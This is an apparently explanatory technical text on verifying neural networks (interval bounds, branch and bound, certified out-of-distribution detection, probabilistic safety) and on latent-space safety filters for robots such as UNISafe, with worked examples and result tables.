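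A verifier is *sound* if everything it declares true is true, and *complete* if it can prove every true property given enough time. LeCates and Wu (2026) note in *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* that their tool, like other leading ones, calculates with rounded numbers, so its soundness holds only up to rounding error.

### Interval bounds and two ensemble members

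*Interval bound propagation* replaces every number in the network with a range. Suppose a layer's inputs lie between *l* and *u*, and the layer multiplies them by weights *W*, adds *b* and applies a ReLU. Its outputs then lie between

*l*′ = ReLU(*W*₊*l* + *W*₋*u* + *b*) and *u*′ = ReLU(*W*₊*u* + *W*₋*l* + *b*),

where *W*₊ contains the positive weights and *W*₋ the negative ones. A negative weight swaps the two ends because a larger input then gives a smaller output. For example, if *p* is between 0 and 1 and *q* between 0 and 0.5, ReLU(2*p* − 3*q* + 1) is at most 2 − 0 + 1 = 3 and at least 0. The computer repeats this layer by layer, which takes little more work than running the network normally.

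The bounds are sound but can be very loose. Suppose two ensemble members output ReLU(*x*) + 0.1 and ReLU(*x*) − 0.1 for an input *x* between 0 and 1. Their difference is always 0.2. Interval propagation gives 0.1 to 1.1 for the first member and −0.1 to 0.9 for the second, so its bounds on the difference are 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 and 1.1 + 0.1 = 1.2. A difference of 1.2 would require *x* to be 1 for the first member and 0 for the second, but both receive the same input.

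Suppose an alarm sounds whenever the members differ by more than 0.5. These bounds allow differences as small as 0 and as large as 1.2, so they can't prove whether the alarm will sound.

LeCates and Wu's tool can avoid much of this looseness. It adds the difference as an extra layer at the end of the network, then works backwards to bound the difference by linear functions of the input. When *x* is between 0 and 1, each ReLU passes *x* on unchanged, so *x* cancels and the difference is exactly 0.2.

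If *x* can be anywhere from −1 to 1, the ReLU has a bend inside the range. The tool then uses the fact that ReLU(*x*) is at most 0.5*x* + 0.5 and at least *αx* for any slope *α* between 0 and 1. Using the upper line for the first member and the lower line for the second, the difference is at most

(0.5 − *α*)*x* + 0.7.

With *α* = 0 or *α* = 1, this can still reach 1.2, but with *α* = 0.5 it is 0.7 everywhere. The method, called α-CROWN, searches for the slopes that give the tightest bounds.

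*Branch and bound* removes the remaining looseness by splitting the problem into cases. When *x* is negative, both ReLUs output 0, and otherwise both output *x*. The difference is exactly 0.2 in each case.

| Method | *x* from 0 to 1 | *x* from −1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate intervals | −0.8 to 1.2 | −0.8 to 1.2 |
| Linear bounds on the difference | 0.2 | −0.3 to 0.7 |
| Linear bounds after splitting at 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

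Each ReLU can double the number of cases if the bounds don't determine the sign of its input, so 30 such ReLUs can produce over a billion cases. A good verifier stops splitting a case as soon as the bounds show whether the property holds there, which often avoids most of this work. But the general problem is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large network.

Even an exact bound on the difference proves only that the members agree. If the right answer were ReLU(*x*) + 1, the two members would be wrong by 0.9 and 1.1 but would still differ by only 0.2. The ensemble members in Cao and Bansal's slippery zone likewise agreed on wrong predictions, and for such an ensemble a verifier could at best prove that the alarm will stay silent. To prove that the alarm sounds whenever a prediction is badly wrong, the verifier would need a formula for the right answer at every input.

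### Certified low confidence on unfamiliar images

As described earlier, Hein and colleagues proved that ordinary ReLU classifiers become extremely confident far from their training data. Researchers at the University of Tübingen then built classifiers with a proven upper limit on their confidence in such regions.

Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, added two density models to a classifier, one fitted to familiar images and one to a broad collection of other images. Let *r* be the density of an input under the first model divided by its density under the second. If the classifier has *M* classes and treats familiar and unfamiliar images as equally likely beforehand, its confidence is at most

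(*r* + 1/*M*) / (*r* + 1).

With ten classes, this limit is 55% for *r* = 1 and 10.9% for *r* = 0.01, where 10% would mean that the classifier rates all classes as equally likely. Both density models are mixtures of Gaussians. If the second model's Gaussians are wider, *r* shrinks towards zero with distance from the data, and the theorem gives a distance beyond which the confidence is close to 1/*M*. The same formulas limit *r* throughout a ball around an image. However, Gaussian mixtures describe images too crudely to give useful limits for photos that resemble the training data.

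Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, used interval bounds to compute an upper limit on a classifier's confidence across a small box of images around each unfamiliar training image, and trained the network to lower that limit. One of their classifiers, trained on ten categories that don't include chimpanzees, is proven to have confidence below 22.7% on every image within 1% of a particular chimpanzee photo.

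Interval bounds get looser with depth, which restricted these classifiers to fairly shallow networks. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021) avoided this in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free* by verifying only a small second network. This network has five layers and estimates the probability *h* that an image is familiar. The combined classifier outputs

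*h* × (large classifier's probability) + (1 − *h*)/*M*.

The large classifier's probability can't exceed 1, so the combined confidence is at most *h* + (1 − *h*)/*M*. With nine classes and *h* proven to be at most 10%, the combined confidence is at most 20%.

The table shows how well both designs separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones. The guaranteed AUROC uses the highest confidence that the bounds allow in the box around each unfamiliar image. The box size is a fraction of the brightness range.

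| Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | Box size | Ordinary AUROC | Guaranteed AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (2020 design) | CIFAR-10 photos | 0.03 | 0.997 | 0.981 |
| CIFAR-10 photos (2020 design) | CIFAR-100 photos | 0.01 | 0.856 | 0.423 |
| CIFAR-100 photos (2021 design) | CIFAR-10 photos | 0.01 | 0.766 | 0.173 |
| Nine kinds of animals (2021 design) | Flowers | 0.01 | 0.969 | 0.575 |
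| Nine kinds of animals (2021 design) | Aircraft | 0.01 | 0.998 | 0.674 |

The guarantee is strong when the two kinds of image look very different and weak when they look similar. The animal photos have a higher resolution than the others. On these photos, Meinke and colleagues' classifier was as accurate as an ordinary one (97%), even with the extra protection.

A controller also needs a threshold, and the results for thresholds are much worse. Meinke and colleagues found that when the threshold lets 95% of familiar images pass, neither their method nor any other could prove a useful limit on the share of unfamiliar images that also pass. Each certificate also starts from an image already labelled as unfamiliar. It shows that small changes to that image won't make the classifier confident, but a robot facing a new image doesn't have the label. The guaranteed AUROC is therefore a score on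 a dataset, even though each image in it has its own proof.

### Verified Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network has a probability distribution over its weights, so a verifier can ask how much of that distribution is safe. Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks*, defined the *probabilistic safety* of a set of inputs *T* and a set of safe outputs *S* as

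P(*f*(*x*; *w*) is in *S* for every *x* in *T*),

where *w* is a random draw from the distribution over weights. Their algorithm draws some weights, puts a box around them and runs interval propagation with ranges for both the inputs and the weights. If every output is in *S*, the whole box of weights is safe. The algorithm repeats this and adds up the probabilities of the safe boxes without counting overlaps twice. The total is a proven lower bound.

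One test of this method used a network that advises pilots how to avoid a mid-air collision. The network has four inputs, one hidden layer of 512 units and nine possible pieces of advice. One property was that the network never recommends a steep descent in a given range of situations. The proven probabilities for four properties ranged from 97.0% to 99.99%. Interval bounds took 26 to 136 seconds per property. Linear bounds gave slightly better results but took 139 to 723 seconds.

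Proofs are harder for images because they need larger networks, which have more weights. To contain 90% of the probability, a box around a million independent, normally distributed weights has to extend about 5.3 standard deviations each way. With weight ranges this wide, a proof can cover only small changes to the input. On handwritten digits with 784 pixels, Wicker and colleagues used an input box of 0.025 for networks with one hidden layer, but only 0.001 for those with two. A standard 8-bit camera image changes in steps of 1/255, or about 0.004, so the smaller box contains no image that such a camera could record other than the original.

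A proof can't correct the weaknesses described earlier in the distribution over weights, so a result of 97% doesn't mean that the advice is right 97% of the time. A controller normally acts on the average prediction over all the weights, and *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) shows how to bound this average for every input in a set.

### Proofs about noisy inputs

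Noise can also enter through the sensor. *Exact Upper and Lower Bounds for the Output Distribution of Neural Networks* (Kofnov, Kapla and colleagues, 2025) shows how to bound the probability that a network's output is below any given value when the distribution of its inputs is known. The method divides the inputs into regions where a ReLU network is exactly linear, then adds up the probability in each region. For other networks, the method first constructs an upper and a lower ReLU approximation.

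The method gives the whole distribution of the output, but the number of regions can grow as the width of the widest layer raised to the power of the number of inputs times the number of layers. With two inputs and three layers of 12 units, this is 12⁶, or about 3 million. With 784 inputs and the same layers, the number would have more than 2,500 digits. In the experiments, at most three inputs were random, and one of the networks had layers of only 32, 16 and 8 units.

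*BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) handles larger networks by checking a narrower property, such as whether the network classifies a noisy image correctly with a probability of at least 95%. It uses branch and bound, but calculates a probability for each case. Suppose the first bounds put the probability of a correct answer between 80% and 100%. The method then splits the possible images into two cases. The probability that the image falls in the first case and is classified correctly is 60% to 61%, and the corresponding probability for the second case is 36% to 38%. The total is at least 96%, so the network meets the 95% requirement.

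With a limit of two minutes per problem, one version of the method solved every problem, in an average of 7 seconds, for a network with ten hidden layers of 1,024 units that took small color photos as inputs. It solved only 57% for a network of the same design that took handwritten digits. Convolutional networks, the usual type for images, were harder still. The two versions solved 13% and 33% of the problems for a convolutional network with four layers of 32 channels.

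The method is exact in theory, but these tests used random sampling to estimate the probabilities in each case. The answers are therefore statistical, with confidence above 99.99% in nearly all problems.

### The gap to robot models

The ten-layer network has about 13 million weights and 3,072 inputs. OpenVLA has seven billion weights, over 500 times as many. A 256-by-256 color image alone contains 196,608 numbers, 64 times the network's number of inputs. Wang and Tsiotras also considered only slight noise around one image at a time, while a robot needs a result that covers everything it may see during a task.

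The number of cases can grow exponentially, so faster hardware alone won't close this gap. Better bounds help, and the tool that won the 2025 competition can handle transformers, the type of network OpenVLA is based on. But Kaulen and colleagues still call neural network verification an open problem. For larger networks, one competing tool replaces the proof with a conformal guarantee.

Meinke and colleagues' design suggests a more practical approach for now, which is to verify a small network that limits what a large one can do. This works only for properties the small network can enforce. For example, a verified speed limiter can cap the robot's speed whatever the policy outputs, but it can't make the policy recognize a glass door.

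### Which images should the proof cover?

Describing the set of inputs is a larger problem. A range for each of four numbers is enough for the collision-avoidance network, but according to *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024), there is no established mathematical way to model the wide variety of camera images a system might encounter.

A box around one photo, meaning every image whose pixels each differ from the photo's by at most a set amount, is a poor substitute for the images a robot's camera could record. If the camera moves sideways by one pixel, the pixels along a sharp edge change from black to white or from white to black. A box that allows every pixel to change that much contains every possible image, and no network gives the right answer for all of them. A small box includes noise patterns that no camera would produce but leaves out the images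 recorded after the robot turns slightly.

One solution is to train an image generator that produces a picture from the robot's state, such as its position and heading, and a few extra numbers for other variation. Connecting the generator's output to the controller's input creates one network with only a few inputs, so a verifier can divide them into cells and follow the robot's motion with reachability analysis. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) used this method to prove that a controller keeps a taxiing aircraft on the runway from a large region of starting states.

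The proof covers only images that the generator can produce from the chosen inputs, so the 2021 paper adds a recall score to compare how well generators cover the real images. Because this score comes from data, the link between the proof and the real camera is still empirical.

The extra inputs pose a similar problem, because a generator usually draws them from an unbounded distribution, while the verifier needs a bounded set. *Support Is All You Need for Certified VAE Training* (Xu, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) presents CIVET, a training method that chooses a box containing the extra inputs with a stated probability, then bounds the decoder's output over that box. For 32 independent, normally distributed inputs, a 95% box extends about 3.2 standard deviations each way, and any guarantee over it excludes the other 5% of draws.

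A designer could strengthen the link to real images by measuring how much the controller's action differs between a real image and the generated image of the same state. Conformal calibration would turn these differences into an error bound, and the verifier could widen the range of possible actions by that bound. The result would then apply to the real camera, but only as a statistical guarantee.

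The alternative is a geometric camera model, as in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*. In a simple camera, an object *X* metres to the side and *Z* metres ahead appears *FX*/*Z* pixels from the center of the image, where *F* is the focal length in pixels. If *F* is 500 and the edge of a post is 1 metre to the side and 4.0 to 4.2 metres ahead, the edge appears between 119 and 125 pixels from the center. The pixels in between may show the post or the background, so the verifier gives each one a range of values that includes both colors.

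The geometric model needs no trained generator, and its bounds hold for every camera position in the range if the real scene matches the description. The designer has to specify the shapes, colors and lighting, which is feasible for a runway or a factory cell, but hardly for a home where people move the furniture. The model doesn't cover a dirty lens or an unexpected bicycle, and a generator may not cover them either.

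### Can a proof about a model support a safety claim?

The same question arises on a larger scale in a debate about AI safety. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving AI systems a quantitative safety guarantee built from three parts. A *world model* describes how the system affects its surroundings, a *safety specification* defines what must not happen, and a *verifier* shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The world model can be any mathematical description, including hand-written physics, and need not be a learned network like those in the earlier sections.

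The guarantee applies only to the model, so it doesn't ensure that the robot will be safe in the real world. A verifier can't check whether the model matches reality, because it analyzes only the model.

Dalrymple and colleagues' proposal contains a partial answer. The world model needs only to cover the effects that matter for the specification and, where feasible, to overestimate the range of what could happen. For example, a robot that brakes from speed *v* on a level floor with friction coefficient *μ* needs a distance of *v*²/(2*μg*), where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. At 2 metres per second, this is 0.23 metres for *μ* = 0.9 and 2.04 metres for *μ* = 0.1. A robot that starts braking 2.1 metres from an obstacle therefore stops in time on any floor in this range, even if it doesn't recognize that the floor is wet. However, it stops much earlier than necessary on dry floors.

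This answer works well for friction because a single range covers nearly every floor, but camera images have no such range. An overestimate certain to cover every image would have to allow any image in any state, and then nobody could prove that a camera-guided robot avoids anything. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists guaranteed safety as a research aim but acknowledges that world models with formal guarantees "remain challenging to construct". It also uses vision as its example of what people can't program by hand, noting that a physicist could write down a rocket-steering algorithm but not the image processing they use to recognize their own mother.

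Supporters of the approach hope to learn suitable models instead of writing them by hand. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues that agents should build models that a verifier can analyse, and correct them as they gain experience. It cites research in which the error of the simplified model can be measured. Measuring this error would be an improvement because it makes the gap between model and world explicit. But a guarantee based on a measured error has the same weakness under distribution shift as conformal calibration.

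The two sides therefore disagree less about robot control than one might expect from the word "guaranteed". A proof can support a safety claim about braking, where a cautious model is easy to justify. When a claim depends on camera images, the proof has to rely on a measured error rate, so the claim can't be stronger than that measurement.

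## Acting on the estimate with a safety filter and a backup

An uncertainty estimate prevents a crash only if the robot acts on it. A *safety filter* checks each action proposed by the robot's ordinary policy, which may be a neural network or a person with a joystick. If an action fails the check, the filter replaces it with one from a *backup policy*, such as braking. The filters below work on the latent state of a world model, so they can guard against failures that are hard to describe with a formula, such as a toppling tower of blocks.

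### One step of the filter

At each step, the robot does the following:

1. The encoder turns the latest image into a latent state *z*.
2. The ordinary policy proposes an action.
3. The world model predicts the next latent state *z*′.
4. Another network computes the *safety value* *V*(*z*′).
5. If *V*(*z*′) is above a small threshold *δ*, the robot carries out the action. Otherwise the backup policy chooses one.

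The safety value measures how close the robot will come to failure if it does its best to avoid it from then on. It builds on a margin *ℓ*(*z*), which is negative in failed states and positive elsewhere. Designers usually get *ℓ* from a classifier trained on labelled examples. The *safety Bellman equation* links the two:

*V*(*z*) = min{*ℓ*(*z*), max *V*(*z*′)},

where the maximum is over all actions the robot could take. The value of a state is therefore the current margin or the best value the robot can reach at the next step, whichever is smaller. If *V* is negative, failure is unavoidable, even if nothing has gone wrong yet.

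Suppose a car drives towards a wall at 2 metres per second and needs 1 metre to stop. The margin is its distance from the wall. At 0.8 metres the margin is still positive, but *V* is −0.2 because the car can no longer stop in time. With a threshold of 0.15 and ten checks a second, the filter brakes at 1.3 metres because driving for another step would reduce *V* to 0.1. The car then stops 0.3 metres from the wall.

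No such formula exists for a latent state with hundreds of numbers, so designers train *V* by reinforcement learning on futures that the world model simulates. They use a discounted version,

*V*(*z*) = (1 − *γ*)*ℓ*(*z*) + *γ* min{*ℓ*(*z*), max *V*(*z*′)},

with *γ* just below 1, which makes the repeated updates converge. The same training produces the backup policy, which picks the action with the highest value. Both inherit the world model's errors. If the model predicts that a car will "teleport" to safety instead of hitting an obstacle, *V* can be positive just before the crash.

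### What the backup has to achieve

The backup must be able to keep the robot safe indefinitely from every state the filter accepts. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) describe a standard way to ensure this in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*. A state is *recoverable* if running the backup from it for a fixed number of steps causes no failure and leaves the robot in a state where the backup can keep it safe indefinitely, such as a standstill. The filter accepts only actions that lead to recoverable states.

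If the filter rejects an action, the backup takes one step. The robot is then one step further along a run already known to be safe, so its new state is recoverable too. A robot that starts in a recoverable state therefore never leaves the recoverable set. This holds if the same action in the same state always has the same result and the filter identifies recoverable states correctly.

Stopping isn't always a safe backup. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025), a robot arm held a pan of wax on a hotplate and had to keep the wax below 72 °C. Freezing the arm would burn the wax, so the backup had to lift the pan. It had to do this early because the wax kept melting for a while after the pan was lifted.

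Kim and his co-authors also describe filters that use a backup plan designed in advance. Such a filter simulates the next several proposed actions and switches to the backup plan if the predicted chance of failure is too high. Engineers can test this plan separately, whereas a learned backup may fail in the same unfamiliar states as the value function trained with it.

### UNISafe: treating uncertainty as failure

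The filter that Seo and colleagues built, called UNISafe, treats an action as a failure if the world model is too uncertain about its result. Five small networks (ten for a simulated car) predict the next latent state from the current one and the action. Their Jensen–Rényi divergence, *u*, becomes an extra entry in the latent state. The margin then changes to

min{*ℓ*(*z*), *κ*(*ε* − *u*)},

where *ε* is the highest acceptable uncertainty and *κ* is a positive constant. With *κ* = 1, *ε* = 0.5 and *u* = 0.7, the margin is −0.2 however safe the predicted state looks. The safety value looks ahead, so the filter also avoids states from which every action would soon lead to an uncertain prediction.

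Seo and colleagues set *ε* by conformal calibration, using 30 held-out runs for the real robot. For each run, they found the level that 90% of the uncertainty values stayed below, and they set *ε* to the 28th smallest of these levels. A new run from the same source then has at least a 90% chance of keeping its uncertainty below *ε* in at least 90% of its steps. Using each run's highest value instead would have covered every step, but in practice it made the threshold too lenient. The guarantee limits false alarms on familiar runs but not misses.

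The first test of UNISafe used a simulated car that had to avoid a round obstacle. The training data were 1,000 careful drives and 50 random ones. A filter that used only the failures in these data classed 30% of unsafe states as safe, compared with 5% for UNISafe. From 181 difficult starting positions, with the car pointing at the obstacle, UNISafe kept the car safe 82% of the time and the other filter 63%. Across all starting positions, both filters kept it safe 97–98% of the time. With 500 random drives instead of 50, the two filters' value functions were equally accurate, so UNISafe's advantage depends on the training data containing few failures.

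In another test, no training drive entered the dangerous region. UNISafe's balanced accuracy was 0.94, but raising the threshold by 0.3 lowered it to 0.71. A density score on the predicted latent state alone reached 0.78. Including the current state and action raised that to 0.93, which supports scoring the whole transition.

A simulated robot arm then had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. The table shows the results from 1,000 starting positions.

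| Filter | Success | Failure | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| UNISafe, using the variance of the members' means | 54% | 18% | 28% |

The version that used the variance had slightly fewer failures than standard UNISafe, but it interrupted the robot so often that more than a quarter of the runs never finished.

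The hardware test used a Franka arm to play Jenga, a game in which players pull blocks from a tower without toppling it. Seo and colleagues replayed 50 action sequences that had previously knocked the tower over. It fell in 8% of the replays with UNISafe and 82% with the filter that ignored uncertainty. Because all the replays were of failures, they don't show how often UNISafe would disrupt a run that would have succeeded. However, a person operating the arm remotely could still tilt and extract blocks with the filter on. The tower's layout was also the same throughout.

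Seo and colleagues claim a statistical guarantee only for the uncertainty threshold. The complete filter also depends on the learned value function and backup, and on the robot starting in a familiar, safe state.

### Sizing the margin by observed errors

UNISafe can't react when the ensemble members agree on a wrong prediction, as they did for the car in the slippery zone. The filter of Cao and Bansal instead relies on observed errors, the gaps between each predicted latent state and the one inferred from the next image. Adaptive conformal calibration turns the recorded errors into a radius *q*. For the next proposed action, the filter searches for the lowest safety value within that radius of the prediction *ẑ*:

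*V̄*(*ẑ*) = min{*V*(*z*) : ‖*z* − *ẑ*‖ ≤ *q*}.

The robot carries out the action only if *V̄*, the lowest value within the radius around the predicted state, is above the threshold *δ*. Suppose *δ* is 0.15 and the predicted state has a value of 0.6, which falls by 0.25 per unit of distance in the worst direction. With a radius of 1, the lowest value is 0.35 and the filter accepts the action, but with a radius of 2 it is 0.10 and the filter switches to the backup. Calibration runs set a maximum for the radius, and the robot starts each run at that maximum because it has not yet observed any errors in that run.

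Their theorem limits how often the prediction error exceeds the radius. With the settings for their simulated arm, there is at least a 95% probability that the error exceeds the radius in no more than 47 of 100 steps. The limit applies to errors in the latent state, not to crashes. The search allows for an error only in the next prediction, while *V* still assumes that the world model is right about all later predictions.

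In the simulated task, the arm had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. Under familiar conditions, Cao and Bansal's filter had the fewest failures and about the same success rate as the others. Cao and Bansal then changed the length of the model's time step or delayed the images. Under these shifts, their filter had the highest success rate, but UNISafe had the lowest failure rate. This was partly because UNISafe stalled, as its uncertainty repeatedly crossed the threshold and triggered the backup. Cao and Bansal's filter also left more runs unfinished, because the ordinary policy was not trained to resume after an interruption.

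Which filter is better depends on the consequences of a failure. Stalling is acceptable if the robot would otherwise break a vase and a person can restart the arm, but much less acceptable in a warehouse where the robot stalls every few minutes.

On hardware, Cao and Bansal used the tomato-throwing task described earlier. They replayed 20 failed and 20 successful throws with each of four filters in each of three conditions, 480 runs in all. Under familiar conditions, all the filters rescued many of the failed throws. When the arm suddenly jerked the tomato out of the dustpan, only UNISafe and the new filter still rescued many. With images delayed by ten steps, the best of the other filters rescued half as many throws as the new one. The replayed actions didn't respond to the filter's interventions, so UNISafe couldn't stall as it had in simulation.

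Searching for the lowest value increased the computing time from about 18 to 40 milliseconds per step, which is still fast enough for a robot that acts 15 times a second. Cao and Bansal state that their method "is reactive and does not provide formal safety guarantees".

Searching everywhere within a radius can also make a filter too cautious, because some points in the latent space don't correspond to anything that could happen. Seo and Bajcsy (2026), in *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, therefore search only a set of plausible outcomes. The set contains distributions over the next latent state that are close to the world model's prediction, and it excludes states unlike the training data. They use conformal calibration to choose the size of the set.

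One of their examples is a simulated car whose steering sometimes reverses direction. Turning right past an obstacle is risky because the car may turn left into it, while driving straight is safe because there is no steering to reverse. A filter that also guarded against implausible outcomes might reject driving straight too. On a Franka arm, their method reduced the failure rate from 44% to 13%. Because the set is built around the model's predictions, it suits variation in the training data, such as how oily a spatula is, but may not cover changes absent from that data.

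### When safe and unsafe scenes look the same

A latent filter can use only the information the encoder keeps. If a safe and an unsafe scene have the same latent state, the filter makes the same decision about a given action in both, so it is wrong in one of them. A better value function or a larger ensemble doesn't fix this, as with the wet floor that looks dry.

The image may never have contained the missing information. The filter that used only a color camera failed to lift the pan of wax in time in 85% of 20 trials, while one that also had an infrared camera always succeeded. The problem was hard to see from accuracy alone. A simple classifier on the encoded color images was 87% accurate at recognizing overheating, mostly because overheating was rare. Its balanced accuracy was only 63%. Kim and colleagues propose measuring how much of the uncertainty about safety an image removes. They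 estimate that color images removed at least 22% and infrared images at least 80%.

Their other task was pouring from an opaque bottle that might contain rice. The camera could show a spill but not whether the bottle was full beforehand. The camera-only model estimated the chance of a spill at below 20% for more than half of the action sequences that then caused one. With a touch sensor on the gripper, this happened only once.

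A world model can also predict its latent state perfectly and still fail to detect that the system is becoming unsafe. In *Latent Safety Filters*, Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026) constructed a system with two state variables, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and an encoder that keeps only *x*₁. The system is unsafe when 1 − *x*₁ − *kx*₂ is negative, where *k* is a positive constant. The controller leaves *x*₁ at zero. If *x*₂ starts at zero, it stays there, but if it starts at any positive value, it grows exponentially.

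If *k* = 1 and *x*₂ starts at 0.01 and grows by a factor of *e* each second, the system becomes unsafe after 4.6 seconds. The latent state stays at zero, exactly as the world model predicts, so Cao and Bansal's check would find no error. No monitor that receives only the latent state and the actions can tell this run from the safe one.

### Margins for a latent certificate

Designers can sometimes prove that a controller is safe in the latent space, for example with a barrier function *B*, which is positive or zero in safe states. The proof applies to the real robot only if it includes an extra margin. Lutkus, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees*, calculated this margin for errors in the latent model.

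Suppose the latent state's true rate of change differs from the predicted one by at most *γ*, and *B* changes by at most *L* per unit of movement in the latent space. (This *γ* is unrelated to the discount factor above.) If the controller keeps the predicted rate of change of *B* at or above −*αB*, then

true rate of change of *B* ≥ −*αB* − *Lγ*.

When *B* falls to −*Lγ*/*α*, the right-hand side is zero, so *B* can't fall any further. The robot is safe if every latent state where *B* is at least −*Lγ*/*α* corresponds only to safe real states.

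Lutkus and colleagues simulated two vehicles that had to stay at least 4.5 units apart. With *L* = 1, *γ* = 1 and *α* = 2, the margin is 0.5, so they designed the controller for a distance of 5 units. The vehicles kept the required distance even when the disturbance pushed them together at full strength. The researchers chose the encoder by hand and assumed the limit on the disturbance. For a learned encoder, *γ* has to hold at every state in the region, which tests on sampled states can't establish.

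*Latent Safety Filters* adds a second margin for states that the encoder can't tell apart. Let *D* be the largest drop in true safety from a chosen reference state to any other reachable state with the same latent state. If *B* never overstates the safety of the reference state, then

true safety ≥ −(*Lγ*/*α* + *D*).

For the two vehicles, *D* is zero because the latent state includes their relative position. If pans with the same latent state can be up to 5 degrees hotter than the reference pan, the designer has to allow for those 5 degrees. A finite margin is enough when the hidden quantity settles by itself, but in the system where *x*₂ grows exponentially, *D* is infinite and no margin is large enough.

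### Measuring how much a latent state mixes up

Calculating either margin requires the robot's true state, which its logs may not contain. Mootz and colleagues instead measure *overlap*, which requires only recorded actions labelled as safe or hazardous. They group similar latent states and actions into cells, and the overlap is the share of safe cases whose cell also contains a hazardous one.

| Cell | Safe cases | Hazards |
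|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 0 |
| B | 30 | 2 |
| C | 20 | 10 |

In this made-up example, the overlap is 50%. A filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse everything in cells B and C to catch all 12 hazards, and those cells contain half of the safe cases. In general, the overlap is the smallest share of safe cases that such a filter can refuse while accepting no recorded hazard.

The bound depends on the size of the cells. Very small cells would each hold one case and give an overlap of zero, so comparisons between encoders need cells of similar size. A trained classifier can make different decisions within a cell, so it may refuse far fewer safe actions than the bound suggests.

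To limit misses, Mootz and colleagues calibrated the filters on one hazard from each of 598 runs, setting the threshold at the 11th smallest danger score. The filter refuses any action that scores at or above the threshold, so it accepts a new hazard from the same source with a probability of at most 2%. If the backup always keeps the robot in recoverable states, the chance of leaving them is also at most 2% per action.

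The chance can add up over a run. If a sixth of the proposed actions were hazardous, as in the recorded data, the limit would be about 0.3% per action, or up to 20% over 60 actions. The recorded actions were also random, so the guarantee doesn't automatically cover the actions a planner chooses.

They compared three designs on a simulated ball that had to roll through a maze. A block stood at a random place in the maze, and the ball's position and speed did not reveal it, so the filter had to detect it from the camera images. The backup was to brake. The first design applied a classifier to the planner's latent state, the second added the safety labels to the world model's training, and the third trained a separate encoder on the safety labels alone.

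| Design | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Block hazards accepted | Reachable goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner's latent state | 96–97% | 30% | 15.3% | 39% |
| Labels added to the world model | 94–96% | 32% | 11.6% | 32% |
| Separate safety encoder | 44–46% | 16% | 2.9% | 72% |

All three filters accepted about 2% of hazards overall, as intended, but the first two accepted many more of the hazards that the block caused. The researchers also compared pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, which made the same action safe in one and hazardous in the other. The filter on the planner's latent state made the same decision for both scenes in all 600 pairs, even though the block was visible in the images. The filter with the separate encoder got both scenes right in 86% of the pairs.

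Without a filter, the planner also reached 72% of reachable goals, but 48% of all its runs ended in a collision, compared with 7% when the filter had a separate encoder. The other two filters had even fewer collisions, partly because they stopped the ball so often. These results come from one maze and one type of world model. They support giving the filter its own encoder, but a separate encoder can recover only information that the images contain, so the wax example would still need an infrared camera.

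### Slowing down, looking again or asking for help

A robot can also respond to high uncertainty without switching to the backup. In *TRIAGE*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) compared two such responses on a simulated arm that had to lift a cube. If the sensor readings looked unusual, the robot took five new readings and averaged them. If the arm's movements differed from an ensemble's predictions, the robot reduced its commands by 30%. The table shows the success rates in 1,000 runs per condition.

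| Response | Noisy sensors | Cube twice as heavy | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.8% | 72.4% | 44.6% |
| Always take new readings | 89.2% | 64.8% | 57.3% |
| Always reduce the commands | 58.4% | 78.3% | 50.2% |
| Do both if either signal is high | 80.6% | 70.1% | 59.4% |
| Match the response to the signal | 94.2% | 84.2% | 80.4% |

Responding in the wrong way was worse than not responding at all. Weaker commands did not reduce the noise in the readings, and taking new readings did not change the cube's weight. The robot can't determine which response it needs from a single uncertainty score that combines both problems.

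Looking again probably helps less on a real robot. The simulator generated each new reading from the cube's true position with fresh random noise, so averaging five of them cuts the typical error by more than half. But five photos of a glass door from the same spot will all show the same misleading view, so the robot would have to move the camera or use another sensor.

Slowing down gives the robot more time to observe and react, and it shortens the stopping distance. Halving a car's speed cuts its braking distance to a quarter. But an action can still be unsafe at reduced speed, as it was when the Waymo car entered the flooded road.

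Asking a person for help makes sense when none of the robot's actions can be trusted. Seo and colleagues added this to UNISafe, so the robot halts and requests help if the uncertainty is above the threshold even for the backup action. In their Jenga demonstrations, the robot kept working when a block had a new color and halted when the scene looked very different from the training images.

Halting is safe only if the robot can wait where it is. The backup therefore has to take over while the robot can still reach a place where it can wait safely, and the designer has to allow for the time a person needs to respond. For example, an arm holding a pan of wax over a hotplate should lift the pan away from the heat before it requests help.
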